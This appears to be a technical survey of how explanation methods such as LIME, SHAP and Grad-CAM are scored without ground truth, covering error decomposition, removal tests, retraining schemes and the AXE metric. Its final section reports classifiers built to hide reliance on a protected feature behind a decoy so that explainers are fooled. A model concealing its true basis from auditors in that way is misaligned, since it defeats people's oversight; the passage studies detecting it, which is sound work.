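# What explanation scores measure when no ground truth is available

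## Which errors can lower an explanation's score?

Many machine-learning models, especially neural networks, predict well but give users no usable explanation of their predictions. Explainable AI research tries to provide one. An explainer is a method that takes a trained model and explains its behaviour, usually one prediction at a time. Well-known examples are LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the trained model's outputs around the input in question; SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide an output among the input features; and gradient maps, which show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel.

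A low score may come from a bad explainer, but it may also come from a model that learned something odd, a mislabelled dataset or a clumsy scoring procedure. Researchers cannot tell which from the score alone. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that introduce or use scores for ranking explainers, and sorted the scores into 41 groups. Most of these scores are computed without a correct explanation to compare with. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, describes this difficulty as a contradiction, because if researchers could read each feature's true importance off a black box, they would have no reason to call it a black box and no need for an explainer.

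### From the labelling rule to the score

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into birds and dogs. The labelling rule is that a photograph with a bird in it belongs to the class "bird". People record a label for each photograph, sometimes incorrectly, and a training algorithm fits a model to the recorded labels. An explainer takes the trained model and one photograph and returns an explanation, such as a heat map over the pixels. A scoring procedure then assigns the explanation a number, often by measuring its distance from a reference explanation that the scorer treats as correct.

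A heat map is one form of feature attribution, which Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, define as a vector with one score for each dimension of the input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use a model small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = 1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₃

Each feature averages zero across the data, and the output for the input (1, 1, 1) is 6. One common rule multiplies each feature's coefficient by the feature's distance from its average. This gives the attribution (1, 2, 3), which sums to the output. If a model has no coefficients, an explainer can change a feature and measure how much the output changes. Setting x₃ to its average lowers the output by 3, the same value the rule gives x₃.

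The two procedures agree here because the features are independent. When features are correlated, equally defensible rules give different answers for the same model. SHAP builds on the Shapley value, which is computed by revealing the features one at a time, recording how much each one shifts the expected output, and averaging over all possible orders. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores a second feature, x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input is (1, 1). If learning x₂ counts as evidence about x₁, then learning it first raises the expected output by 0.8 and learning it second adds nothing, so x₂ gets the average, 0.4, and x₁ gets 0.6. Chen and colleagues call this the observational version. In the version they call interventional, the calculation treats the unknown features as independent of the known ones, so x₁ gets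 1 and x₂ gets 0.

The same thing happens with real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional rule gave body mass index no credit, but the observational rule gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses.

"The attribution of the model" therefore has no definite value until someone chooses a rule for assigning credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues more generally that only an explanation's purpose and use, not its form, can determine exactly what it claims about the model.

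### Faithful to the model, or convincing to people

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused qualities of an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction.

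A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words would have no connection to the model's reasoning.

They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgement, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also exclude human-provided correct answers, because a good explainer has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. This strict position disqualifies many popular scores as measures of faithfulness, though not as measures of plausibility, which matters for other purposes. It does not supply a replacement. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding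 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody observes a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore rely on proxies with different assumptions, and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

### Two sources for a reference

When a score does use a reference explanation, the reference can come from the rule that generated the labels (a data reference) or from what the trained model computes (a model reference). Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) draw the same distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* and choose the model reference, even for models that rely on spurious correlations.

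Some researchers judge explanations against the data rather than the model. Their main example is the suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical relation to the label but still improves predictions. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the same noise alone, and the label depends only on the signal. A good model computes x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise. The model's output therefore depends on x₂, but if an explanation marks x₂ as important, anyone who takes "important" to mean "related to the label" will draw a false conclusion. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) defines importance as statistical dependence on the target and uses such cases to question whether faithfulness is a good surrogate for correctness. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that various popular attribution methods systematically give suppressors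 non-zero importance.

The dispute seems to be more about which question an explanation should answer than about facts, and Chen and colleagues take roughly that view. In their loan example, an applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the explanation should be about the bank's actual model. Setting the interventional rule's top-ranked features to their averages lowered the predicted risk of default much more than doing the same with the observational rule's. In their gene example, the scientist wants to learn about biology, not about one particular model. The researchers simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did.

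### Where the errors enter

Explainer error is the difference between the explanation and what the model does. This is the error a test of an explainer is supposed to find.

Model error is the gap between what the model does and the rule behind the correct labels. A model with high accuracy can still have this error, because it can reach right answers from the wrong features. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) created the error deliberately by pasting every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting model scored 97% on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them. A faithful heat map for such a model should highlight the sky, which most people would see as a flaw in the heat map.

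Label error means wrong class labels, or wrong human annotations of the reasons for a label. It enters at three places, with different effects.

Wrong training labels change the model, but the error can be hard to detect from heat maps. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels in their bird-and-dog data, test accuracy was 88%, against 94% with clean labels. For the mislabelled pictures, the model's heat maps closely resembled those from a model trained on the correct labels, with structural similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

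Wrong labels can also affect the scoring itself, even when they haven't affected the model. A scorer may ask for an explanation of the labeled class, or keep only the pictures the model classified correctly, and both steps depend on the label. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the validation set of ImageNet, the standard collection for image classification. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the pictures deserved more than one label, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the dataset's classes.

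Some datasets also record which words or image regions justify a label, and scorers use these marks as references. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two hate-speech collections in which annotators had marked the decisive words. Agreement on those words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.49 for the English collection and 0.62 for the Portuguese one. Two people can reasonably mark different words, so disagreement isn't necessarily error, but a majority vote turns their marks into one "correct" set and hides the variation. For images, scorers can use the boxes that annotators drew around objects, but *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) identifies missing objects as the main annotation error in four widely used collections. An explainer that correctly highlights an unboxed object would lose points.

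Scoring error is any error that the metric, the altered inputs, a simulator or a judge adds while producing the score. The choice of metric alone can determine which explanation scores better. Suppose the reference is (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). By straight-line distance, the explanation (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) scores better than (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), at 0.07 against 0.55. By rank correlation, (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) scores better because it puts the features in the same order as the reference. Akhavan Rahnama also warns about the choice of metric, but the numerical example given there does not show the problem, because the explanation with the better rank correlation also has the smaller distance and the higher cosine similarity.

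These errors occur together in practice. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 explanations that a language-model judge had scored zero. It attributes 43.5% of the failures to poor reference labels, 11% to the judge, and only 27% to plain mistakes by the explainer.

### How the errors add up, and how they cancel

For feature attributions, simple bookkeeping connects explainer, model and label error. Let e be the explanation, r the reference, a_f the attribution of the model and a_g the attribution of the labelling rule. Then

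e − r = (e − a_f) + (a_f − a_g) + (a_g − r)

The terms on the right are explainer error, model error and label error. The equation always holds because it only adds and subtracts a_f and a_g, but these have definite values only if the same fixed rule for assigning credit, on the same scale, is applied to the model and the labelling rule. Wrong training labels affect a_f − a_g because they change the model, while wrong annotations affect a_g − r. A metric adds scoring error when it reduces the vector e − r to one number. Removal tests, which delete features and record the change in output, use no reference r, so the equation does not describe them directly.

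Suppose the labelling rule uses only feature 1, so a_g = (1, 0). The model relies mostly on feature 2, a shortcut, so a_f = (0.2, 0.8). The table compares a faithful explanation, (0.2, 0.8), and an unfaithful one, (1, 0), with both a correct data reference and a faulty annotation that splits the credit evenly.

| Explanation e | Reference r | Explainer error | Model error | Label error | Total e − r |
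|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.8) | (−0.8, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.8) |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, −0.8) | (−0.8, 0.8) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.8) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.3, 0.3) |

Against the correct data reference, the unfaithful explanation gets a perfect score because its large explainer error exactly cancels the model error. The faithful explanation scores badly because it reveals the shortcut. Against the faulty annotation, the faithful explanation scores higher, but only because the annotator's mistake happens to be in the same direction as the model's. A perfect score therefore shows only that the errors sum to zero, not that each error is zero.

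With a model reference, r equals a_f, so the last two terms cancel whatever the labelling rule is. This leaves only the explainer error, e − a_f, and the model's shortcut no longer affects the result. The unfaithful explanation now differs from the reference by (0.8, −0.8), and the faithful one matches it exactly. Using this reference requires knowing a_f.

Earlier papers have raised the danger of cancellation. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) objected that the usual reference explanations rest on the assumption that a network cannot learn irrelevant objects, so they do not expose an explainer whose maps look right when the network has learned the wrong thing. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly note that a heat map that looks sensible to the eye may mean that the model and explainer are both sound or that both are flawed.

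Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, show how much a score can change while the explainer stays the same. They trained a network to recognise lung conditions in chest X-rays, explained it with Grad-CAM (a common heat-map method for image networks), and compared the maps with regions that radiologists had outlined. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the hit rate was 0.11. It rose to 0.58 when they fine-tuned the network to pull its heat maps into the outlined regions, and fell to 0.03 when they instead fine-tuned it to push the maps out. Predictive performance hardly changed (an AUC of 0.83 or 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The hit rate therefore can't be read as a grade for Grad-CAM alone. However, the experiment does not prove that the networks came to rely on different parts of the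 lung, because the fine-tuning acted on the heat maps themselves and may have changed explainer error as well as model error.

When researchers know the true function, they can measure the parts separately. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) do this in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* for curves that show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. Their decomposition is the closest published one to the equation above. They add and subtract the model's own curve to split the bias of an estimated curve into a part from the estimation and a part from the model, and they treat variance similarly. They know the true curve because they use simulations. Outside a simulation the true curve is unknown, and researchers cannot determine three unknown terms from a single observed total.

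### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem. When explanations perform poorly in an evaluation, nobody can be sure whether the explainer or the black-box model is at fault. The paper covers explainers, such as LIME and SHAP, that explain each prediction separately and need no access to the model's internals. It sorts evaluations of these explainers into five types by the assumption each relies on.

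| Type of evaluation | Assumption | What else could be at fault, according to Akhavan Rahnama |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness measures | Removing important features changes the output a lot; slight noise in the input changes the explanation only a little | The model may respond wrongly or abruptly to the altered input |
| References from synthetic data | A good explanation matches the importance built into the data generator | The model may have learned something else |
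| References from interpretable models | A good explanation matches the importance found in a simple, transparent model | Nothing: the reference comes from the very model under explanation |
| Model randomisation | Scrambling the model changes its explanations substantially | The scrambled model may still make meaningful predictions |
| Human-grounded evaluation | People can predict the model's output from the explanation, or the explanation resembles human reasoning | People may misunderstand the task, or the model may solve it differently |

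The central claim is that only references from interpretable models avoid the blame problem. Such a reference sets r equal to a_f in the equation, so a poor result must come from the explainer, provided that the credit rule and the metric are sound. The choice of credit rule matters even for a model as simple as logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Some researchers use the weights as the reference, which makes the correct explanation the same for every input. Akhavan Rahnama prefers each weight multiplied by the feature's value, which makes the correct explanation depend on the input.

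The definition also doesn't cover every possible fault. It includes two main possible sources of error, the explainer and the model, and the paper adds human subjects where they take part. It has no separate category for wrong labels and annotations.

Akhavan Rahnama concedes that this approach has drawbacks. Researchers have to work out a new reference for every class of model. More seriously, these explainers are meant for black-box models, and one that describes a logistic regression accurately may still fail on a deep neural network.

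## When features are removed to test an explanation, what is measured?

Akhavan Rahnama prefers a reference taken from the weights of a transparent model, but no such reference can be obtained from a deep network. Researchers therefore often score explanations of deep networks with removal tests. They delete, mask or replace the features that an explanation ranks highest and record how the model's output changes. If the model relied on those features, the output should drop.

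A removal test needs no reference explanation and, in its basic form, no labels or annotations. It also doesn't penalise an explainer for revealing that the model uses a shortcut. For example, Adebayo and colleagues' bird classifier relies on the sky, so painting over the sky should lower its score for "bird", and a heat map that highlights the sky should do well on the test.

An image network needs a value for every pixel, so a tester can't delete pixels and must replace them with something, such as black, blur or noise. The test measures the model's response to that substitute.

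### The main scores

Let s(x) be the model's score for the class it predicts on the input x, usually a probability. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, removes the features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the drops. With N features,

AOPC = (1/N) · Σ [s(x) − s(x without the top i features)], summed over i = 1, …, N

In the earlier linear model, f(x) = 1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₃, at (1, 1, 1), 0 is the average of each feature and stands for "removed". The correct order removes x₃, then x₂, then x₁. The cumulative drops in output are 3, 5 and 6, so AOPC is 4.67. The reverse order gives drops of 1, 3 and 6 and an AOPC of 3.33. A deletion curve plots the output itself rather than the drop, so a small area under it is good. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the top-ranked features first, so a large area is good.

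DeYoung and colleagues introduced two related scores for text in 2020. They apply to a selected set of words R:

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the selected words. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means that the selected words were enough to support the prediction. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two names for whole rankings, where comprehensiveness is the AOPC and sufficiency is the AOPC of the reversed ranking.

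All of these scores depend only on which features come first. The attributions (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 300) get the same AOPC. Infidelity also tests the sizes of the numbers. The tester draws a random perturbation I, subtracts it from the input, and compares the change that the attribution φ predicts with the change that occurs:

infidelity(φ) = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Lower infidelity is better. For the linear model, φ = (1, 2, 3) predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But the formula is designed for slopes, and many explainers return contributions. At the input (2, 1, 1), multiplying each coefficient by the feature's distance from its average gives (2, 2, 3), a correct set of contributions that sums to the output. Infidelity gives these contributions a worse score unless the tester first divides each one by that distance.

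Prediction-gap scores are computed by adding random noise to features instead of deleting them. PGI, the prediction gap on important features, is the average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, where s is the model's output and x′ is the input x with noise added to its k top-ranked features. PGU is the same average with noise added to the other features, and a low PGU is good. Because both scores use the absolute difference, a rise in the model's output counts as much as a fall. Testers usually compute both scores for a range of k and report the area under each curve.

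### Exact scores that disagree

Suppose a model returns the larger of two features, f(x) = max(x₁, x₂). For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. As before, 0 stands for a removed feature. An explanation selects x₁ alone. Keeping only x₁ gives max(1, 0) = 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible value. Removing x₁ gives max(0, 1) = 1, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible value.

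If the model returns the smaller feature instead, the results reverse. Keeping only x₁ gives min(1, 0) = 0, so sufficiency is 1, its worst possible value. Removing x₁ also gives 0, so comprehensiveness is 1, its best possible value.

Both scores are correct. In the first model, x₁ is sufficient but not necessary for the output, while in the second it is necessary but not sufficient. Readers can't tell which is meant from an explanation that only describes x₁ as "important".

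*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all conflict on a single output. Its example has four features, an output of 20 when all four are present, and three candidate attributions. Infidelity is measured here by switching off one feature at a time, while the other two scores use the top two features.

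| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution gets the better score once. In the example, switching a feature on never lowers the model's output, so the conflict does not depend on an erratic response.

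### A removal test is itself an explainer

A removal test is itself a way of deciding which features matter. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that when AOPC deletes a single word, the drop it records in the model's output is exactly the score the leave-one-out explainer would give that word. In their view, the test measures how similar two explainers are, and there is no prior reason to assume either is right.

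Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, make the argument more general. Consider any score that samples altered inputs n around x and penalises the gap between the model's actual output and the linear forecast s(x) + φ·(n − x). For each input, some φ makes the penalty as small as possible. An explainer that returns this φ cannot lose. If the penalty is the squared gap, the winner depends on where the altered inputs come from:

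| Altered inputs | Attribution with the best score |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise around x | LIME |
| Gaussian noise with a variance close to zero | The gradient |
| Inputs that switch some features to their dataset averages, with suitable weights | SHAP |

For a small perturbation I, the change in the network's output, s(x) − s(x − I), is approximately the gradient times I. If the perturbations are noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, infidelity is approximately σ² times the squared distance between the explanation φ and the gradient. *FRInGe* (2026) computes infidelity from 50 perturbations per image with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a network is nearly linear over such short distances, this score mostly measures how close an explanation is to the gradient.

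For a model that returns the larger of two features, the best explanation depends on the choice of perturbations. If the perturbations switch off one feature at a time, the output never changes, and (0, 0) is the perfect explanation. If they switch off both together, any two numbers that sum to 1 are perfect. If all three perturbations are equally likely, the best explanation is (1/3, 1/3), while SHAP gives (1/2, 1/2).

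Rawal and colleagues extend their argument to PGI, which they describe as the same kind of penalty but with absolute gaps instead of squared ones.

As defined, PGI uses only an explanation's ranking of the features, not a forecast of how much the output will change, so LIME does not win by construction. For a given k, the best score always goes to an explanation whose top k features are the ones that change the output most when noise is added to them.

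Other tests also favour certain explainers by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some scores check whether the attributions sum to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and that explainers designed to meet this condition pass trivially. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, add a scaled copy of the heat map to the image and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. The plain gradient scored best. But the gradient is the direction in which a small step of fixed size changes the model's output most, so this test favours it from the start.

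Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, used a removal test to train an explainer. Their network, Ra-NEM, is trained to produce heat maps with the best possible insertion and deletion curves. They compared it with eight other explainers on four image classifiers, scoring each by the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Ra-NEM had the highest average, 0.494. The runner-up averaged 0.455 over only three of the classifiers, and the widely used RISE averaged 0.422.

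Ra-NEM's higher scores are a real improvement if the curves define faithfulness, which Møller and colleagues state as an assumption. Without that assumption, the scores show only that training for a score raises it. Ra-NEM still came fifth on one classifier, VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect that this is because Ra-NEM predicts each map in one pass, whereas most of its rivals work on the model's output for each image separately.

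Even a perfect optimiser may not find a ranking that is best at every length, because one may not exist. Suppose the output is 0.4 if x₃ is present, plus 0.6 if x₁ and x₂ are both present. The best single feature to keep is x₃, but the best pair is x₁ and x₂, so no ranking can be best at both lengths.

Ju and colleagues tested how much the choice of substitute for removed text can affect which explanation method scores best. They trained BERT, a language model, to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 collection as positive or negative. They then compared leave-one-out, which deletes a word; Marg, which averages over likely replacements for the word; and HEDGE, which scores a span of text by replacing everything else with padding. Arrows show whether a higher or lower score is better.

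| Explainer | AOPC, delete ↑ | AUC, delete ↓ | AOPC, replace ↑ | AUC, replace ↓ | AOPC, pad ↑ | AUC, pad ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | **0.526** | 0.378 | 0.666 | 0.935 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.588 | **0.391** | **0.617** | 0.928 | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 | **0.978** | **0.984** |

Leave-one-out ranks first when the test deletes words, and Marg ranks first when the test replaces them with likely alternatives. HEDGE ranks last in all four of those columns but first in the two that use padding. The deletion and replacement tests differ only in what they substitute for the removed words. The padding tests also change which words they remove, padding those that the explanation ranks as unimportant. HEDGE's first place may therefore be due as much to the switch from testing whether the important words are necessary to testing whether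 they are sufficient as to the padding.

The ranking of explainers does not always depend on what replaces the removed features. Møller and colleagues tested noise, zeros and blur on one classifier. Ra-NEM's score ranged from 0.261 to 0.466, but it ranked ahead of RISE with all three replacements, and RISE ranked ahead of a third explainer.

### Inputs the model has never seen

A classifier trained on natural photographs may not respond sensibly to a photograph with parts blacked out. Suppose an explainer correctly marks a bird's head, and the tester blacks it out. If the network treats the dark patch as part of a bird, its score for "bird" stays high and the test wrongly counts against the explainer. If the tester instead blacks out pixels marked by a random explanation, black dots are scattered over the whole picture. The dots may disrupt every edge and texture, so the "bird" score collapses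 and the random explanation rates highly.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) reports that a plain removal test sometimes rated completely random explainers above ones that matched a known correct explanation. Removing features alters the input, which adds scoring error that looks like explainer error. The size of the effect depends on the model, since some networks cope with missing pixels better than others.

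Nielsen and colleagues also found that deletion and insertion gave contradictory results, which they attribute to the sharp contrasts created by replacing pixels. Unfamiliar inputs may not be the whole cause, because deletion tests whether features are necessary and insertion tests whether they are sufficient, and these tests can disagree even on familiar inputs. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) responds by treating removal scores as complementary evidence about what a model relies on, not as a definitive measure.

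A partial remedy is to compare each explanation with a bad one tested on similarly damaged inputs. In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) subtract the score of the reversed ranking from that of the original. A result near zero means that the ranking is about as good as an average one. For a table of data with ten features, they scored all 3,628,800 possible rankings. The subtraction kept the original order of 85% of pairs, which matched the result of averaging more than six random explanations and took much less computation. But keeping the original order is one of the method's design goals, so if odd responses to altered inputs have put two explanations in the wrong order, the subtraction will tend to leave them that way.

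Researchers can redraw a synthetic scene without the object, which leaves no blank area in the image. For ordinary data, they have mostly tried training the model on inputs with features removed.

### Retraining and fine-tuning

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019. The tester removes each explainer's top-ranked pixels from the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy has fallen. Because the new network is trained on images with missing pixels, such images are no longer outside its training distribution.

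ROAR retrains the model after removing features, so, as Nielsen and colleagues object, the score comes from a different network than the one the explanation describes. Suppose a model uses x₁ and ignores x₂, an exact copy of it. The correct explanation names x₁. If the tester removes x₁ and retrains, the new model can learn to use x₂ instead. Accuracy then stays the same, and the correct explanation gets a poor score. ROAR therefore measures something closer to how much information about the labels is lost with the removed features, which is a fact about the data. Label errors also affect the score, because ROAR uses the recorded labels both to retrain the model and to compute its accuracy.

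The shape of the removed region can also reveal the image's class. If an explainer outlines a bird precisely, removing the bird's pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a new network trained on the altered images can learn to recognise that shape. Accuracy then stays high, and the explainer gets a lower score because it was precise. Zheng and colleagues call this information leakage and credit the observation to Rong and colleagues.

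F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model once, on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. No explainer influences the masks, so their shape cannot leak an explainer's answer into the training. During the test, F-Fidelity removes a random portion of the top-ranked features, never exceeding the share removed in fine-tuning. It tests all explainers on the same model, so it doesn't need to train a separate one for each.

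Zheng and colleagues checked the method on explanations whose correct order they knew. They took an established explainer's heat maps and replaced growing shares of them with noise, from 0% to 100%. A good score should rank the cleanest version first and the noisiest last. The table gives the rank correlations for the test that removes top-ranked pixels. By the paper's sign convention, −1 means the score recovered the known order and +1 means the order was reversed. R-Fidelity is the random partial removal without the fine-tuning.

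| Images and explainer | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR almost exactly reversed the order for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, and F-Fidelity only partly recovered it. In three of the four rows, random partial removal alone gave a perfect result, so the fine-tuning made a visible difference only in the hardest case. When the test removed low-ranked pixels instead, all four methods recovered the order in every row. On SST-2 sentences, with a small recurrent network, even plain removal made no errors in the overall ranking. The unfamiliar-input problem seems to vary considerably with the data, the model and the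 direction of removal.

The check assumes that the original heat maps are good and that noise makes them worse. It shows that a score can detect noise, but it doesn't show whether the score can help a practitioner choose between two explainers that are wrong in different, systematic ways, which is the choice practitioners usually face.

F-Fidelity also keeps two of ROAR's difficulties in a milder form. The fine-tuned model still differs from the model that needed explaining, and fine-tuning on inputs with missing parts may make it spread its reliance over more features. The score still depends on the labels, too. For each picture, the basic formula starts at 1 if the model's original answer matches the recorded label and 0 if it doesn't, then subtracts 1 if the answer after removal matches. Suppose the model correctly classifies a picture of a bird, and removing the bird changes its answer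 to "dog". The explanation scores 1 − 0 = 1 if the recorded label is correct, but 0 − 1 = −1 if the label is mistakenly recorded as "dog".

### Comparing scores across models

Researchers also use removal scores to argue that one model is easier to explain than another. Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading venues that compare AOPC across models, and they show with two linear models why this can mislead. Both take four features, and both output 1 for the input (1, 1, 1, 1):

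f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

The correct attributions are the coefficients. Removing features in the correct order lowers f₁ by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an AOPC of 0.75, and lowers f₂ by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an AOPC of 0.90. Both explanations are exactly correct, and the scores differ only because f₂ depends mostly on one feature.

Their remedy is to find the highest and lowest AOPC that any ranking could achieve for the model and input, and rescale:

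normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both perfect explanations now score 1. An exact search has to try every ranking, which is feasible for texts of about a dozen words. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which extends only the most promising partial rankings. The beam search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text.

On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalisation changed the order of models much more than the order of explainers. On news texts, the rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for explainers. Someone who only wants to compare explainers on one model can probably skip the extra computation, although Edin and colleagues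 say they have not tested enough cases to rule out exceptions.

A correctly computed explanation can still fall short on a normalised score. Edin and colleagues also consider a model that outputs 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present. The highest possible AOPC is 0.6, reached by removing x₁ and x₂ first. The lowest is 0.325, which requires removing one feature from each pair before finishing either pair. The model's Shapley values, (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15), give the best possible comprehensiveness, 0.6, but a sufficiency of 0.4, when the best possible is 0.325. No single ranking achieves the best value on both measures for this model.

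The search also uses the same masked inputs as the original test, and these are unlike the data the model was trained on. Because the search looks for the feature ranking with the highest score, it is itself another explanation method that relies on a removal test.

For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that removal scores may penalise some explainers merely because the scores they assign to features cause the test to discard a different amount of information. It proposes normalising for the expected information loss, so that compact and diffuse explanations are compared more fairly.

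### Scoring without altered inputs

Rawal and colleagues avoid altered inputs entirely. They begin with three principles for scoring explanations of individual predictions:

- **Local contextualisation:** when the input changes, the score should not always favour the same explanation.
- **Model relativism:** when the model changes, the score should not always favour the same explanation.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score should not change if the model changes only its responses to inputs unlike the real data.

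PGI violates the third principle, which causes problems even for a simple model that outputs 1 if x₁ is above zero and ignores x₂. At the point (2, 2), an explanation should rank x₁ first. But with noise of standard deviation 0.5, x₁ almost never crosses zero, so PGI is almost 0 for both features. With a standard deviation of 1, x₁ crosses zero about 2% of the time, and with 2, about 16%. PGI can only distinguish the features when the noise is large enough to produce points that may look nothing like the data. Choosing the right amount of noise would require knowing roughly what the explanation should be.

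AXE, their alternative, works as follows:

1. For each input, take the n features with the largest absolute attributions.
2. Drop all other columns from the dataset.
3. Find the k data points nearest to the input in the remaining columns.
4. Predict the model's output for the input from the model's outputs for those neighbours.
5. Report the share of inputs for which the prediction matches the model's actual output.

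In the example, neighbours that resemble the point in x₁ all have output 1, so an explanation that names x₁ scores about 1.0. Neighbours that resemble it only in x₂ have outputs split between 0 and 1, so an explanation that names x₂ scores about 0.5. AXE uses the model's outputs, not the recorded labels, so label errors do not affect the score.

The main experiment used credit and criminal-justice data and models that mislead LIME or SHAP. Each model bases its decisions on a protected feature, such as sex or race, but the explainer names a harmless decoy. Rawal and colleagues wrote explanations by hand that named either the protected feature or a decoy, and checked which kind each metric ranked higher. AXE ranked the explanations that named the protected feature higher in all 10 settings. PGI failed to do so in 3 settings and PGU in 7. In one credit setting, AXE gave 1.000 to explanations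 that named the protected feature and 0.680 to those that named the decoy, while PGI gave them 0.032 and 0.148, respectively.

This is good evidence that AXE can detect a deception that PGI and PGU miss. But in these settings the feature the model uses is also the one that best predicts its output, so the experiment could not show what happens when they are different features.

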